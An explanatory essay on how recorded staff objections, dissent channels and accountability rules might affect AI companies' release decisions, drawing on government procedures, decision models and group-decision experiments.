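# Documented internal dissent and AI deployment decisions

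## What a recorded objection is and what it is meant to do

A recorded objection is a written statement that a decision is wrong, which the organisation keeps with its record of that decision. The author may sign it or stay anonymous. Several US government agencies have formal procedures for receiving such statements. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six of them by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces their origins. The State Department set up the first in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Later ones often followed an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, created its procedure a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, and NASA created one after each of its two shuttle disasters. AI companies now make decisions that some of their staff think are dangerous. Keeping a similar record might help these companies make better decisions,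 or it might mainly settle who takes the blame.

Suppose a company is about to release a new AI model. An employee who tested it for dangerous capabilities thinks the tests were inadequate, perhaps because the team made too few attempts to draw out what the model can do. She tells her manager, who disagrees, and the release goes ahead on schedule. Her options are much like the four that the Congressional Research Service described for American diplomats who dislike an order in *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017): go along with it, ask for other work, object through a formal procedure, or resign. A written objection can make a difference only through the people who approve the release, since it changes neither the model nor the test results. They may learn something from it, or act differently because they expect to have to explain themselves later.

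### Who decides on a release

A deployment decision is a decision to release an AI system to users or to use it inside the company. The decision-maker is whoever has authority to approve, delay or stop the deployment. The leading developers name that person or body in a safety framework, a published policy that also states which risks the company tests for.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards go to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose others. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster" a release and that the leadership may decide without it. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision, and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee can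 review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the decision on whether to go ahead to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, company experts draft a Risk Report on the models in service, and colleagues comment on weak methods or missing evidence. Those comments go with the report to the two decision-makers, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who choose some of the directors. The board and the trust must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the risk anyway. An evaluator at Anthropic can therefore probably get her criticism to the directors, but nobody has to answer it, and the procedure covers the periodic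 report rather than each release.

These arrangements are changing, especially at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting its framework. Who does the testing there is also in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers both a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July and the company's reply that the team remains.

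### Forms of objection

The evaluator's objection can take several forms, which differ mainly in how hard they are for the organisation to ignore. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Where it goes | What the objector can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in a meeting | Whoever is in the room, and the minutes if anyone takes them | Nothing |
| Memo to file | The project's records or the author's own | Nothing; the decision-maker may never see it |
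| Non-concurrence: a reviewer's written refusal to sign off a document or decision, with reasons | The document awaiting signature | Those who want the signature have to deal with the reasons or go ahead visibly without it |
| Message through a dissent channel: a formal route past the objector's own managers | Senior decision-makers | Delivery, and perhaps a reply |
| Appeal that someone must rule on | An official above or outside the original dispute | A ruling with reasons |
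| Power to stop the decision | The decision itself | The release waits until the objector agrees |

A comment counts as a recorded objection only if somebody writes it down. The power to stop a decision is a veto, and the table includes it mostly to show what the other forms lack. Some arrangements fall between a recorded objection and a veto. POGO found that at NASA a contested decision usually waits, but a manager may proceed by accepting responsibility for the risk.

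The order does not rank usefulness for every purpose. A memo to file cannot inform a decision-maker who never opens the file, but it may be the first thing an investigator or a court asks for after an accident. A non-concurrence needs a document that somebody wants signed, and AI companies may soon have more of those. In a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued for requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. A reviewer could refuse to sign such a document while the run was on hold.

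The timing of an objection matters about as much as its form. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff who worked on a proposal can file a non-concurrence before it becomes final, and anyone who disputes the final decision can file a "differing professional opinion" afterwards. For an AI release, the difference between objecting before and after can be large. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though users will already have had it for a while. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the company cannot get them back even if an appeal succeeds.

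### Reporting and resolution channels

POGO sorted the dissent channels it studied by what happens after an objection arrives. A reporting channel delivers the objection to senior people and may bring a reply. In the State Department's channel, the best-known example, dissenters are due a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, according to the Congressional Research Service, but not a ruling on who is right. A resolution channel must end in a reasoned ruling, usually with a right of appeal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA have resolution channels.

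A reporting channel is cheap to run and has the modest purpose of bringing leaders views that layers of management would otherwise filter out. By that standard, it succeeds whenever leaders learn of a view and can consider it, so a channel could succeed for decades without changing any decisions.

Resolution channels take longer and use more of senior people's time, but in POGO's assessment they are also much more likely to produce identifiable changes. Some of the difference in results may come from the kind of question they handle rather than from the obligation to rule on it. Resolution channels exist mostly at agencies whose disputes are technical, and technical disputes are easier to settle. A panel of engineers can establish whether a calculation was wrong, but it is much less clear what a panel could establish about whether a war is wise.

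An objection to an AI release tends to raise both technical questions and questions about acceptable risk. Other experts could examine and rule on whether the evaluators gave the model enough attempts or the right tools. They could not settle how much risk is worth accepting for the release, so a ruling on that could at most require the decision-maker to state a position.

The two types also treat anonymity differently. An anonymous message can still inform its reader, but whoever rules on an objection normally needs to question its author, so resolution channels typically don't offer anonymity. The nuclear regulator lets an objector stay anonymous by using a surrogate to pass messages back and forth. This probably wouldn't hide anyone in a small AI evaluation team, where the content of the objection could well identify its author.

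### Disagreement and wrongdoing

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation. The evaluator in the example has no wrongdoing to report. Nobody lied to her or broke a rule; her manager looked at the same results and thought they were good enough. She would have wrongdoing to report if the manager had deleted a failed test, or if the company had publicly claimed to have run a test that it never ran.

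Most disputes about AI releases are probably like hers, because the companies' own standards leave so much to judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy written to meet Californian and European rules, describes the finding on whether a model has reached a risk threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra has reached the highest tier of cyber risk in its framework. The company based this on expert assessments and several days of test results. An employee who read the same results and reached the opposite conclusion would have been disagreeing with colleagues and would have had no misconduct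 to expose.

The law mostly protects people who expose misconduct. POGO found that whistleblower statutes for US federal employees do not cover many kinds of policy dissent. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles these employees' retaliation complaints, called it "untested" whether the statutes would cover the use of a dissent channel. In POGO's example, an Energy Department employee objects when the department closes a programme for detecting nuclear explosions, which might count as a protected report of danger or as a debatable policy disagreement. Employees of AI companies come under different statutes, but those also generally require a reasonable belief that there is a breach of law or a serious danger. An objection that "the tests should have been better" does not clearly meet either condition, though an evaluator with evidence of a specific and grave danger would have a stronger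 claim.

Company rules can make the same distinction between reporting a violation and disagreeing with a judgment. Anthropic promises to investigate staff reports that it has broken its own policy, to protect the people who make them from retaliation, and to update the board on such reports every quarter. Comments on the quality of a Risk Report go to the decision-makers, but Anthropic does not promise to investigate them. OpenAI makes the distinction less sharply, since its staff may raise concerns about how the company implements its framework as well as about violations. Where the difference in treatment is large, staff have a reason to present a disagreement as an accusation, which harms the accused and probably the argument as well.

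Retaliation is punishment for objecting or reporting, and it ranges from exclusion from meetings to dismissal. It can silence people who were never its target. This chilling effect depends on what colleagues think happened, so even a dismissal on other grounds can cause it. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, the company said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers feared the way the company talked about their dismissal had already made open disagreement harder.

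### What a record could change

The most obvious benefit of a recorded objection is that it can inform the decision-maker. Several people stand between an evaluator and a chief executive, and each shortens what they pass on, so a doubt about the quality of a test is easily lost. Showing that a record had this effect requires evidence that the decision-maker learned something new from it and acted on it, for instance by delaying the release, ordering another test or limiting who could use the model. Dated documents can sometimes establish both. An unchanged decision is harder to interpret, since the decision-maker may have read the objection carefully and rejected it for good reasons. Objectors can also be wrong, so a changed decision is not always a better one, and evidence of improvement has to include how things turned out, or at least an independent judgement of who had the better argument.

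A record might also make decision-makers more careful because someone may read it later. This could happen even when nobody objects, as long as decision-makers know that somebody could. Experimenters can test for this effect by randomly assigning some people to expect that others will examine their decisions, then comparing them with people who don't expect it. Case histories are much less help, because a careful decision that drew no objection leaves little to notice. AI companies also already write down their reasons. OpenAI, for example, says that it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. If such a document already makes executives careful, an objection filed next to it may add little. Some of what looks like care could also be self-protection, such as writing longer paperwork or moving the real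 discussion to phone calls.

A record may also serve only to shift blame, moving responsibility for a bad outcome without changing the decision. Both sides can use it this way. The evaluator can show that she warned the company, and the executive can show that the company heard the warning, answered it and overruled it through the proper procedure, which may look better than never having asked. If records did nothing else, decisions would be the same with or without a channel for objections, but the consequences for individuals after a failure would differ. We would also expect many objections to arrive after the real decision, ask for no particular change, and get replies that restate the existing position.

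A written objection gives an executive a reason to be more careful about a release only if the executive expects to answer for a bad one. The record's usefulness is therefore not undermined when investigators use it to assign responsibility after an accident, but it would be by a finding that the prospect of blame had made no difference beforehand.

A single well-known disaster is weak evidence about whether objections carry useful information. Investigators search the files after an accident and often find a warning, but few people search the files of launches and releases that went well, where warnings may have been just as common. Judging how informative objections are requires knowing how many came before decisions that turned out fine, and that number is usually missing. Many agencies with dissent channels do not publish even how often staff use them, and when POGO asked, several declined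 to say or did not reply.

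## Theory: when a written objection changes a decision and when it only protects its author

Whether an objection should stop a release depends largely on how often staff object when nothing is wrong. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of the models a company plans to release have a serious defect, such as a dangerous capability that the tests missed. Delaying a release causes a loss of 1 unit but gives the company time to find and fix any defect. Releasing a defective model causes a loss of 5 units. If the chance of a defect is *p*, releasing causes an average loss of 5*p*, so delay is better when 5*p* is more than 1, or *p* is above 20%. An executive who knows only that the chance is 10% should release.

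Now suppose that staff object to 60% of defective releases and 15% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 releases, 100 are defective and 900 are sound, so the executive receives 60 objections to defective models and 135 to sound ones. An objection therefore raises the chance of a defect from 10% to about 31% (60 in 195), and the executive should delay. If nobody objects, the chance falls to about 5% (40 in 805).

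Without objections, the company would release everything and have 100 failures, at a cost of 500. If it delays whenever somebody objects, the delays cost 195 and the 40 failures nobody warned of cost 200, for a total of 395. The company is therefore better off acting on every objection, even though more than two-thirds of them turn out to be wrong.

Fear changes these numbers in a way that is hard for the executive to notice. Suppose staff come to believe that the company fired someone for objecting, and then object to only 20% of defective releases and 5% of sound ones. The executive receives 20 objections to defective releases and 45 to sound ones. The chance of a defect after an objection is 20 in 65, still 31%, so each objection deserves the same response as before. But staff now flag a third as many defective releases, and the chance of a defect when nobody objects rises to 80 in 935,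 or 8.6%.

That last figure matters more when failures are worse. If a failure were 15 times as bad as a delay, the threshold for delaying would be a 1 in 15 (6.7%) chance of failure, and the executive should delay unless something reassures him. Silence from candid staff would be enough, because it puts the chance of failure at 5%, but silence from frightened staff would not.

Objecting can also become routine if staff learn that investigators will ask who gave a warning, and start objecting to most releases to be safe. Suppose they object to 90% of defective releases and 70% of sound ones. The executive then gets 90 objections to defective models and 630 to sound ones, so only 12.5% of the objections are to defective models. He is right to release anyway, because delaying after every objection would bring total losses to 770, far more than if nobody had objected. Yet when the 100 defective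 releases fail, investigators will find a warning on file for 90 of them, and the executive will look reckless to anyone who doesn't also count the 630 warnings about sound models.

| Per 1,000 releases, 100 of them defective | Candid staff | Frightened staff | Routine objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections to defective models | 60 | 20 | 90 |
| Objections to sound models | 135 | 45 | 630 |
| Chance of a defect after an objection | 31% | 31% | 12.5% |
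| Chance of a defect after silence | 5% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Best response to an objection | Delay | Delay | Release |
| Total cost with that response | 395 | 465 | 500 |

With these costs and a 10% starting chance of a defect, an objection should stop a release only if staff are at least 2.25 times as likely to object to a defective model as to a sound one. This ratio is 4 for candid staff and about 1.3 for routine objectors. In the example, fear leaves the ratio at 4 because it silences the same share of well-founded and unfounded objections. Real fear might silence them unequally. The remaining objections will be more reliable than before if fear mainly deters people who are unsure, and less reliable if it deters those with the most damaging evidence.

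A formal model of courts supports a similar conclusion about routine objection. In *Whistleblowing and compliance in the judicial hierarchy*, a whistleblower can alert a higher court that a lower court is not complying, though doing so is burdensome. These alerts are most informative when they are rare, and past a certain point more of them reduce compliance. This suggests that objecting should take some effort, preferably more for weak objections than for strong ones. A requirement to give specific reasons probably has this effect, while the risk of losing one's job does not.

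Specific reasons also let the executive check the claim instead of simply delaying or releasing. If a check reliably finds any defect, and the chance of a defect is 12.5%, the check is worth paying for at up to half the cost of a delay. So even routine objections could be useful if they are precise enough to check cheaply.

### Requiring more than one approval

Companies can also guard against mistakes by having several people approve a release. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared organisations in which a project needs two approvals with organisations in which either of two reviewers can approve it. Requiring both approvals stops more bad projects but also more good ones.

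Suppose two reviewers judge independently and are each as accurate as the candid staff, approving 85% of sound models and 40% of defective ones. If both must approve, the company releases only 16 of the 100 defective models but delays about 250 of the 900 sound ones. If one approval is enough, it releases 64 defective models and delays only about 20 sound ones. The total cost is highest when both must approve, at 414, compared with 395 for a single reviewer and 376 when one approval is enough.

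This follows from Sah and Stiglitz's general result that requiring both approvals is the better rule only if a project should be rejected when the reviewers disagree. In the example, one approval and one objection leave the chance of a defect at about 17%, slightly below the 20% threshold. If a failure were six times as bad as a delay instead of five, the threshold would be 16.7% and requiring both approvals would be better. A company that is unsure how bad a failure would be therefore can't be sure whether one reviewer's objection should stop a release.

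The result leaves out incentives and assumes that reviewers tell each other only whether they approve. When a written objection gives reasons, a reviewer who was ready to approve can read them and change his mind.

Political scientists have applied similar reasoning to public agencies. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended earlier work on organisations' backup systems into a theory of both kinds of error: approving what should wait and delaying what should go ahead. He applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle. His later book, *Acceptable Risks* (1997), adds the Food and Drug Administration, whose political superiors want it to avoid accidents without delaying important new drugs. AI companies are under similar pressure from both sides, so counting only the bad releases an approval rule prevents would make strict rules look better than they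 are.

### What the decision-maker stands to lose

The executive in these calculations weighs the harms of failure and delay as the company or the public would. A real executive may not, because much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. Suppose a failure would hurt him personally only three times as much as a delay. His threshold for delaying the release is then a one-in-three chance of a defect, so he will release even after an informative objection has put that chance at 31%.

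A written record can correct this. If he would lose an extra 2 after a failure that someone had warned of in writing, perhaps through being fired or facing a hostile inquiry, his total loss would be 5. His threshold then falls back to 20% and he delays, even if he had already heard everything in the memo in conversation.

The penalty can also be too large. If a documented warning adds 7 to his penalty for a failure, the total is 10 and his threshold for delaying falls to 10%. He will now delay even after a routine objection, when the chance of a defect is 12.5%. Anyone willing to write a memo then has something close to a veto, and the company delays seven sound models for every defective one.

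He also has a reason to keep objections off paper. If the evaluator tells him her doubts over the phone, he can release at an expected personal loss of about 0.92 (31% of 3). If she sends a memo, his best choice is to delay, for a loss of 1. The difference is small, but suggesting a call takes little effort. Publishing the record may strengthen this incentive. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that experts who have to publish transcripts of their meetings will hold earlier meetings out of public view, and they test this on the committee that sets US interest rates.

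A record might even make an executive less careful. If a file showing that he answered the objection cuts his personal loss from a failure to 2, he will release the system unless the chance of a defect is above 50%.

Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes three ways government officials protect themselves from blame. They manage how events look, move formal responsibility to someone else, or choose procedures that are easy to defend. Executives could use a dissent channel in any of these ways, by citing it as proof of openness, letting a review panel take responsibility for the ruling, or following its steps so closely that nobody can fault them. Hood does not regard all blame avoidance as harmful, since fear of blame can also make officials do their jobs properly. On his account, a new record-keeping rule would probably change behaviour, though not necessarily as its designers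 hoped.

Pay can also discourage warnings. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, studied a worker who privately learns early on whether a project is likely to succeed. The employer can get this information without extra cost only if she will not use it to change the project's outcome. If she intervenes, the outcome depends less on the worker's effort, so rewarding success motivates him less. This problem affects people who report on their own projects more than evaluators who didn't build the model, which is one reason to want evaluators whose pay does not depend on the release.

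### Why experts hide their disagreements

Like executives, committee members may prefer to keep disagreement quiet. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models members who want to make the right decision but also want outsiders to think them competent. Outsiders see the decision but never learn whether it was right. In the model, competent members always read the evidence correctly, so open disagreement proves that at least one member is not competent.

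The working-paper version, Visser and Swank (2005), includes an example with a committee of two. Suppose outsiders give each member a 50% chance of being competent. They would raise this to 60% if they learned that the two had agreed, and lower it to 33% if they learned that the two had disagreed. Once the committee has decided, both members, including the one who lost the argument, benefit from claiming that they agreed all along.

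Members' concern for their reputations can also distort the decision. In one example, a project looks bad beforehand and is worth doing only if both members favour it. Outsiders who see the committee go ahead infer that the members agreed, and estimate a 60% chance that each is competent. If the committee doesn't go ahead, they estimate 45%, because the members may have disagreed. Members who care enough about looking competent will sometimes go ahead even when their evidence is split. Those who care most will also exaggerate the project's merits to their colleagues.

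Reputational concern pulls an expert committee towards whichever choice seemed less likely beforehand, which is not always action. In the worked example, release is the normal choice, so a committee anxious about its reputation would lean towards delay. Critics of AI companies usually worry about the opposite, and commercial pressure could easily outweigh the lean towards delay.

The argument for hiding disagreement is also weaker when people can see how a decision turned out. If a release visibly goes wrong, the member who objected looks better than those who approved it, and so has good reason to want the objection on file. Visser and Swank add that some members gain from looking independent, or from showing the group they represent that they argued its case. An evaluator who speaks for a safety team might be in that position.

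### Retaliation and protection

Promising to act on every report can make retaliation easier. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a manager who may be corrupt, an employee who knows whether he is, and a head office that depends on the employee's reports. The manager cannot see what the employee reports, but he can see whether head office investigates. If it investigates after every report and never otherwise, he can infer from an investigation that the employee reported him. He can therefore keep the employee quiet by threatening severe punishment after any investigation, and because no investigation follows, he never has to carry out the threat.

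Head office can weaken the threat by sometimes investigating without a report. An investigation then no longer shows that an employee talked, and a manager who relies on threats must sometimes go to the trouble of punishing an employee who kept quiet. Leaving some reports uninvestigated also helps, because head office then needs fewer investigations of honest managers to keep managers unsure whether an employee reported them. With Chassang and Padró i Miquel's illustrative payoffs, their formulas imply investigating half of the managers whom employees report and about 5% of the rest.

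An AI company could copy this by reviewing a random selection of releases that drew no objection, so that starting a review would not expose an objector. This would help only objectors whose names stay secret, and the company would have to spend time on releases that nobody doubted. The model concerns corruption, and it assumes that both sides can commit in advance to what they will do. In an honest disagreement about test results, the manager has less to hide and usually already knows who disagrees with him.

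Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that if some employees may be malicious, any number of reports under a single policy is compatible with any amount of corruption, from none to universal. Head office can learn more by changing its policy. They recommend first making it safe enough for people to complain, then raising both rates of investigation in proportion. A fall in complaints during the second step is evidence of less corruption.

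In *Whistleblowing*, Ting (2008) finds that legal or contractual protection for objectors can do harm, although it seems a more direct remedy. In his model, an employee's effort determines how good a project is, and a manager decides whether to approve the project and whether to discipline the employee. The employee can reveal the project's quality to a politician, who may overrule the manager. Protecting the employee makes it harder for the manager to motivate him. Protection is always worthwhile if the manager tends to reject projects, but if he tends to approve them, the loss of effort can outweigh the information gained, and the best policy may be to ban whistleblowing.

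This result seems to count against protecting staff at AI companies, because their managers presumably lean towards approving releases, but only weakly where the company separates testing from development. The employee in Ting's model reports on a project whose quality depends on his own work. An evaluator reports on other people's work, so protecting her doesn't make the developers lazier. It could make her less diligent, but that seems a smaller risk than losing her warnings.

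### Leaving instead of objecting

An employee who disagrees can also resign. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) calls leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, since managers have more reason to listen to someone they might lose. Loyalty keeps people in place long enough to argue. Hirschman was sceptical about tolerated dissenters, citing the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Once colleagues treat someone as the official doubter, they can predict what he will say and discount it, while he feels he has done his duty and stays. He resembles the routine objector in the worked example, except that his objections may be correct.

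### Predictions that data could test

These models give different predictions about what organisations' records should contain:

- If objections are informative, they should be clearly more common before bad decisions than before good ones. Besides the files of decisions that turned out well, researchers would need to know whether the projects that managers delayed really had defects.
- If fear is silencing staff, objections should become rarer while more failures occur without a warning on file. Better products would also reduce the number of objections, but unwarned failures would fall too. In the worked example, halving the share of defective models would cut unwarned failures from 40 to 20, whereas fear raises them to 80.
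- If staff object to protect themselves, objections should multiply after an inquiry that punishes people for keeping quiet. A smaller share of them should prove right.
- If records make decision-makers more careful, people who expect scrutiny should make better decisions, with more delays of defective projects in particular. If records make them too cautious, most of the additional delays will be of sound projects.
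- If publicity drives disagreement off paper, formal dissents should fall when an organisation starts publishing its records, while private interviews or surveys find as much disagreement as before.

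## Experiments on dissent and accountability

Laboratory experiments can test some of these predictions directly, because experimenters can choose a problem with a known right answer and control who hears an objection or expects to explain a decision. They can also detect effects that the worked example left out. In that example, an objection was useful only for what it revealed about the objector's own evidence, but in a group it may also prompt everyone else to share what they know.

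### Groups that fail to pool what they know

Suppose three people review a planned release. All three know the same two reasons to go ahead, and each also knows one reason to wait that the others don't. Each reviewer counts two reasons for release and one against, so all three favour it. If they pooled what they know, they would count two for and three against. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a situation in which the group's combined information points to the right choice but no member's own information does.

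Groups do badly at hidden profiles, which are decisions where the information needed to identify the best option is split among members. In Stasser and Titus's original 1985 experiment, 83% of groups found the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when it was split up. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) gives two reasons. Groups tend to bargain over their members' first preferences instead of discussing the evidence. When they do discuss it, they mostly repeat facts that several people already know and that suit the speaker's preference.

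Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but it didn't. Groups split between two wrong options chose the right one 12% of the time, against 24% for groups that began in agreement. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspected the idea deserved a better test. They asked 447 students, in groups of three, to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. Each student saw only some of these points, which made the best candidate look worst. The students memorised their information and wrote down a preference, and the researchers used those preferences to form the groups.

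| Group before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favour the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member has all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped groups even when every member was initially wrong, but this difference (12 successes against 2) is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed from the start, members mentioned no facts and simply told each other whom they preferred, then chose that candidate.

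The larger benefit came from having a member who was right, but the researchers could not assign that role at random. They used students who had picked the best candidate from misleading information, and those students may have differed from the rest in other ways. It is also unclear how much one dissenter can influence two colleagues. In this study, groups with one dissenter succeeded about 44% of the time, as did groups in which all three members disagreed. In a 2002 experiment by some of the same researchers, groups with one dissenter succeeded only 5% of the time.

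If these results carry over to companies, even a mistaken objection can be useful because it makes colleagues share facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves, so objectors should not be judged only by how often they are right. But the benefit seems to come from the discussion that follows. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that reading a dissenting view may not have the same effect as arguing about it, so a memo that reaches a chief executive without a meeting could lose much of its value. The students they studied also knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that their group had enough information to identify that person, assurances a release committee would not have.

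### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that assigning somebody to argue the other side, as a company might do before every release, works as well as real disagreement. She argues that a minority view makes people consider a problem more broadly, including options that neither side has proposed. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that even a mistaken challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree.

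Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere dissent with a devil's advocate. Participants considered a compensation case and saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people but had been written in advance by the researchers. Two of the three agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards, people who had faced the devil's advocate mostly listed further support for their original view.

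Nemeth, Brown and Rogers followed this up in 2001 by measuring the number and quality of the solutions people produced. They also varied whether participants knew what the devil's advocate really thought. The sincere dissenter prompted better work than any version of the devil's advocate. Nemeth's explanation is that people can't properly argue with somebody who is pretending. Neither experiment shows that groups reached the right decision more often, since both measured the ideas individuals came up with.

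An assigned critic still seems better than none. Researchers have often compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* that past research found both techniques improve group performance compared with relying on expert advice without built-in conflict. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis for much the same conclusion, but point out that the benefit could come from following a structured procedure rather than from the disagreement. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions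 than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan.

People who object through a dissent channel mean what they say, but a devil's advocate raises objections every time, even when everyone who really disagrees is afraid to say so.

### Having to explain a decision

Having to explain themselves can make people think harder, depending on when they have to do it and to whom. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the other half afterwards.

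The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of the death penalty scored 1, and someone who worried about both terrible crimes and wrongful executions scored 3. Among people who wrote before taking a position, those facing a listener of unknown views averaged 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the anonymous group. Among people who had already taken a position, the effect reversed. Those facing the listener put their effort into defending what they had said and averaged 1.39, compared with 1.64 for the anonymous group. People's thinking narrowed only when they had both stated a position and faced an audience, since the anonymous participants thought in about the same way whether they wrote before or after taking a position.

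People who knew their listener's politics, and had not yet committed themselves to a position, gave more liberal answers to a liberal and more conservative answers to a conservative.

An older experiment by Fox and Staw more closely resembles the position of an executive with a troubled product. According to Tetlock and colleagues, decision-makers in the experiment were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

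Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this literature to establish when accountability reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse, and found cases of all three. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability to help, it must come before the decision, and people must respect the audience, not know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Hall (2015) lists harms that other kinds can cause, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

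A recorded objection could meet all of these conditions or none. An executive who has to answer an evaluator's memo before deciding on a release may look at the evidence again, but if the memo arrives after the launch announcement, he will probably defend the launch. The condition that the views of the people one answers to are unknown is harder to meet inside a company, where senior staff usually know what the chief executive wants. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency professionals, simulated a meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always make participants rely on the most accurate information, and it could also make them emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

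### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Organisations can hold people accountable for how they reached a decision or for how it turned out. Most laboratory studies favour accountability for how the decision was reached. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments in which people who had to justify their methods made better-calibrated probability estimates and were less inclined to keep investing in failing projects. One exception was a study by de Langhe and colleagues, in which accountability for results worked better on tasks that called for an overall impression rather than step-by-step analysis.

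Patil and colleagues doubt that the advantage of holding people accountable for their methods rather than their results carries over to organisations. In most of these experiments, participants had to explain their reasoning without knowing what the evaluator counted as good reasoning, so they had to consider every possible objection. Employees usually know the approved procedure and can satisfy the evaluator by following it. An executive who has to answer an objection under five standard headings can write something under each without reconsidering anything. The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently. People accountable for their methods usually had an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while some of those accountable for results only received a bonus for getting the answer right.

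A much longer experiment reversed the usual result. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 volunteers who forecast political events for ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. They randomly assigned the volunteers to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. Scores for reasoning depended partly on signs of diligence, such as how often people updated their forecasts, and partly on how useful other forecasters found their written explanations.

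The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125. The averaged forecasts of people accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, compared with 0.33 for those accountable for their reasoning and 0.30 for those accountable for both. The difference between the first two groups was small (*d* = 0.23 standard deviations), but it grew over time. A separate group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.41, but the researchers did not assign people to that group at random, so some of the difference may reflect who was in it.

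Accountability for reasoning instead helped forecasters share knowledge more effectively, so people who read their explanations improved their own forecasts. Dissent channels exist in large part to share knowledge in this way.

Accountability for results also worked under conditions that AI companies can't easily copy. The forecasters got feedback on their accuracy about three times a month. An executive who approves a few releases a year may never find out whether some of them were mistakes, particularly if the danger was a small chance of something very bad. A company in that position has too few results to go on, so it has to judge the reasoning behind its releases, whatever the forecasting study suggests.

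### Handing over a decision and the blame for it

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured how much blame people escape by letting someone else decide. Students played in groups of four for real money. One player, the dictator, could split 20 points equally, or give 9 points each to himself and a partner and 1 point each to the other two. Or he could let the partner choose between the two splits. One of the other two players could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points away from anyone in the group.

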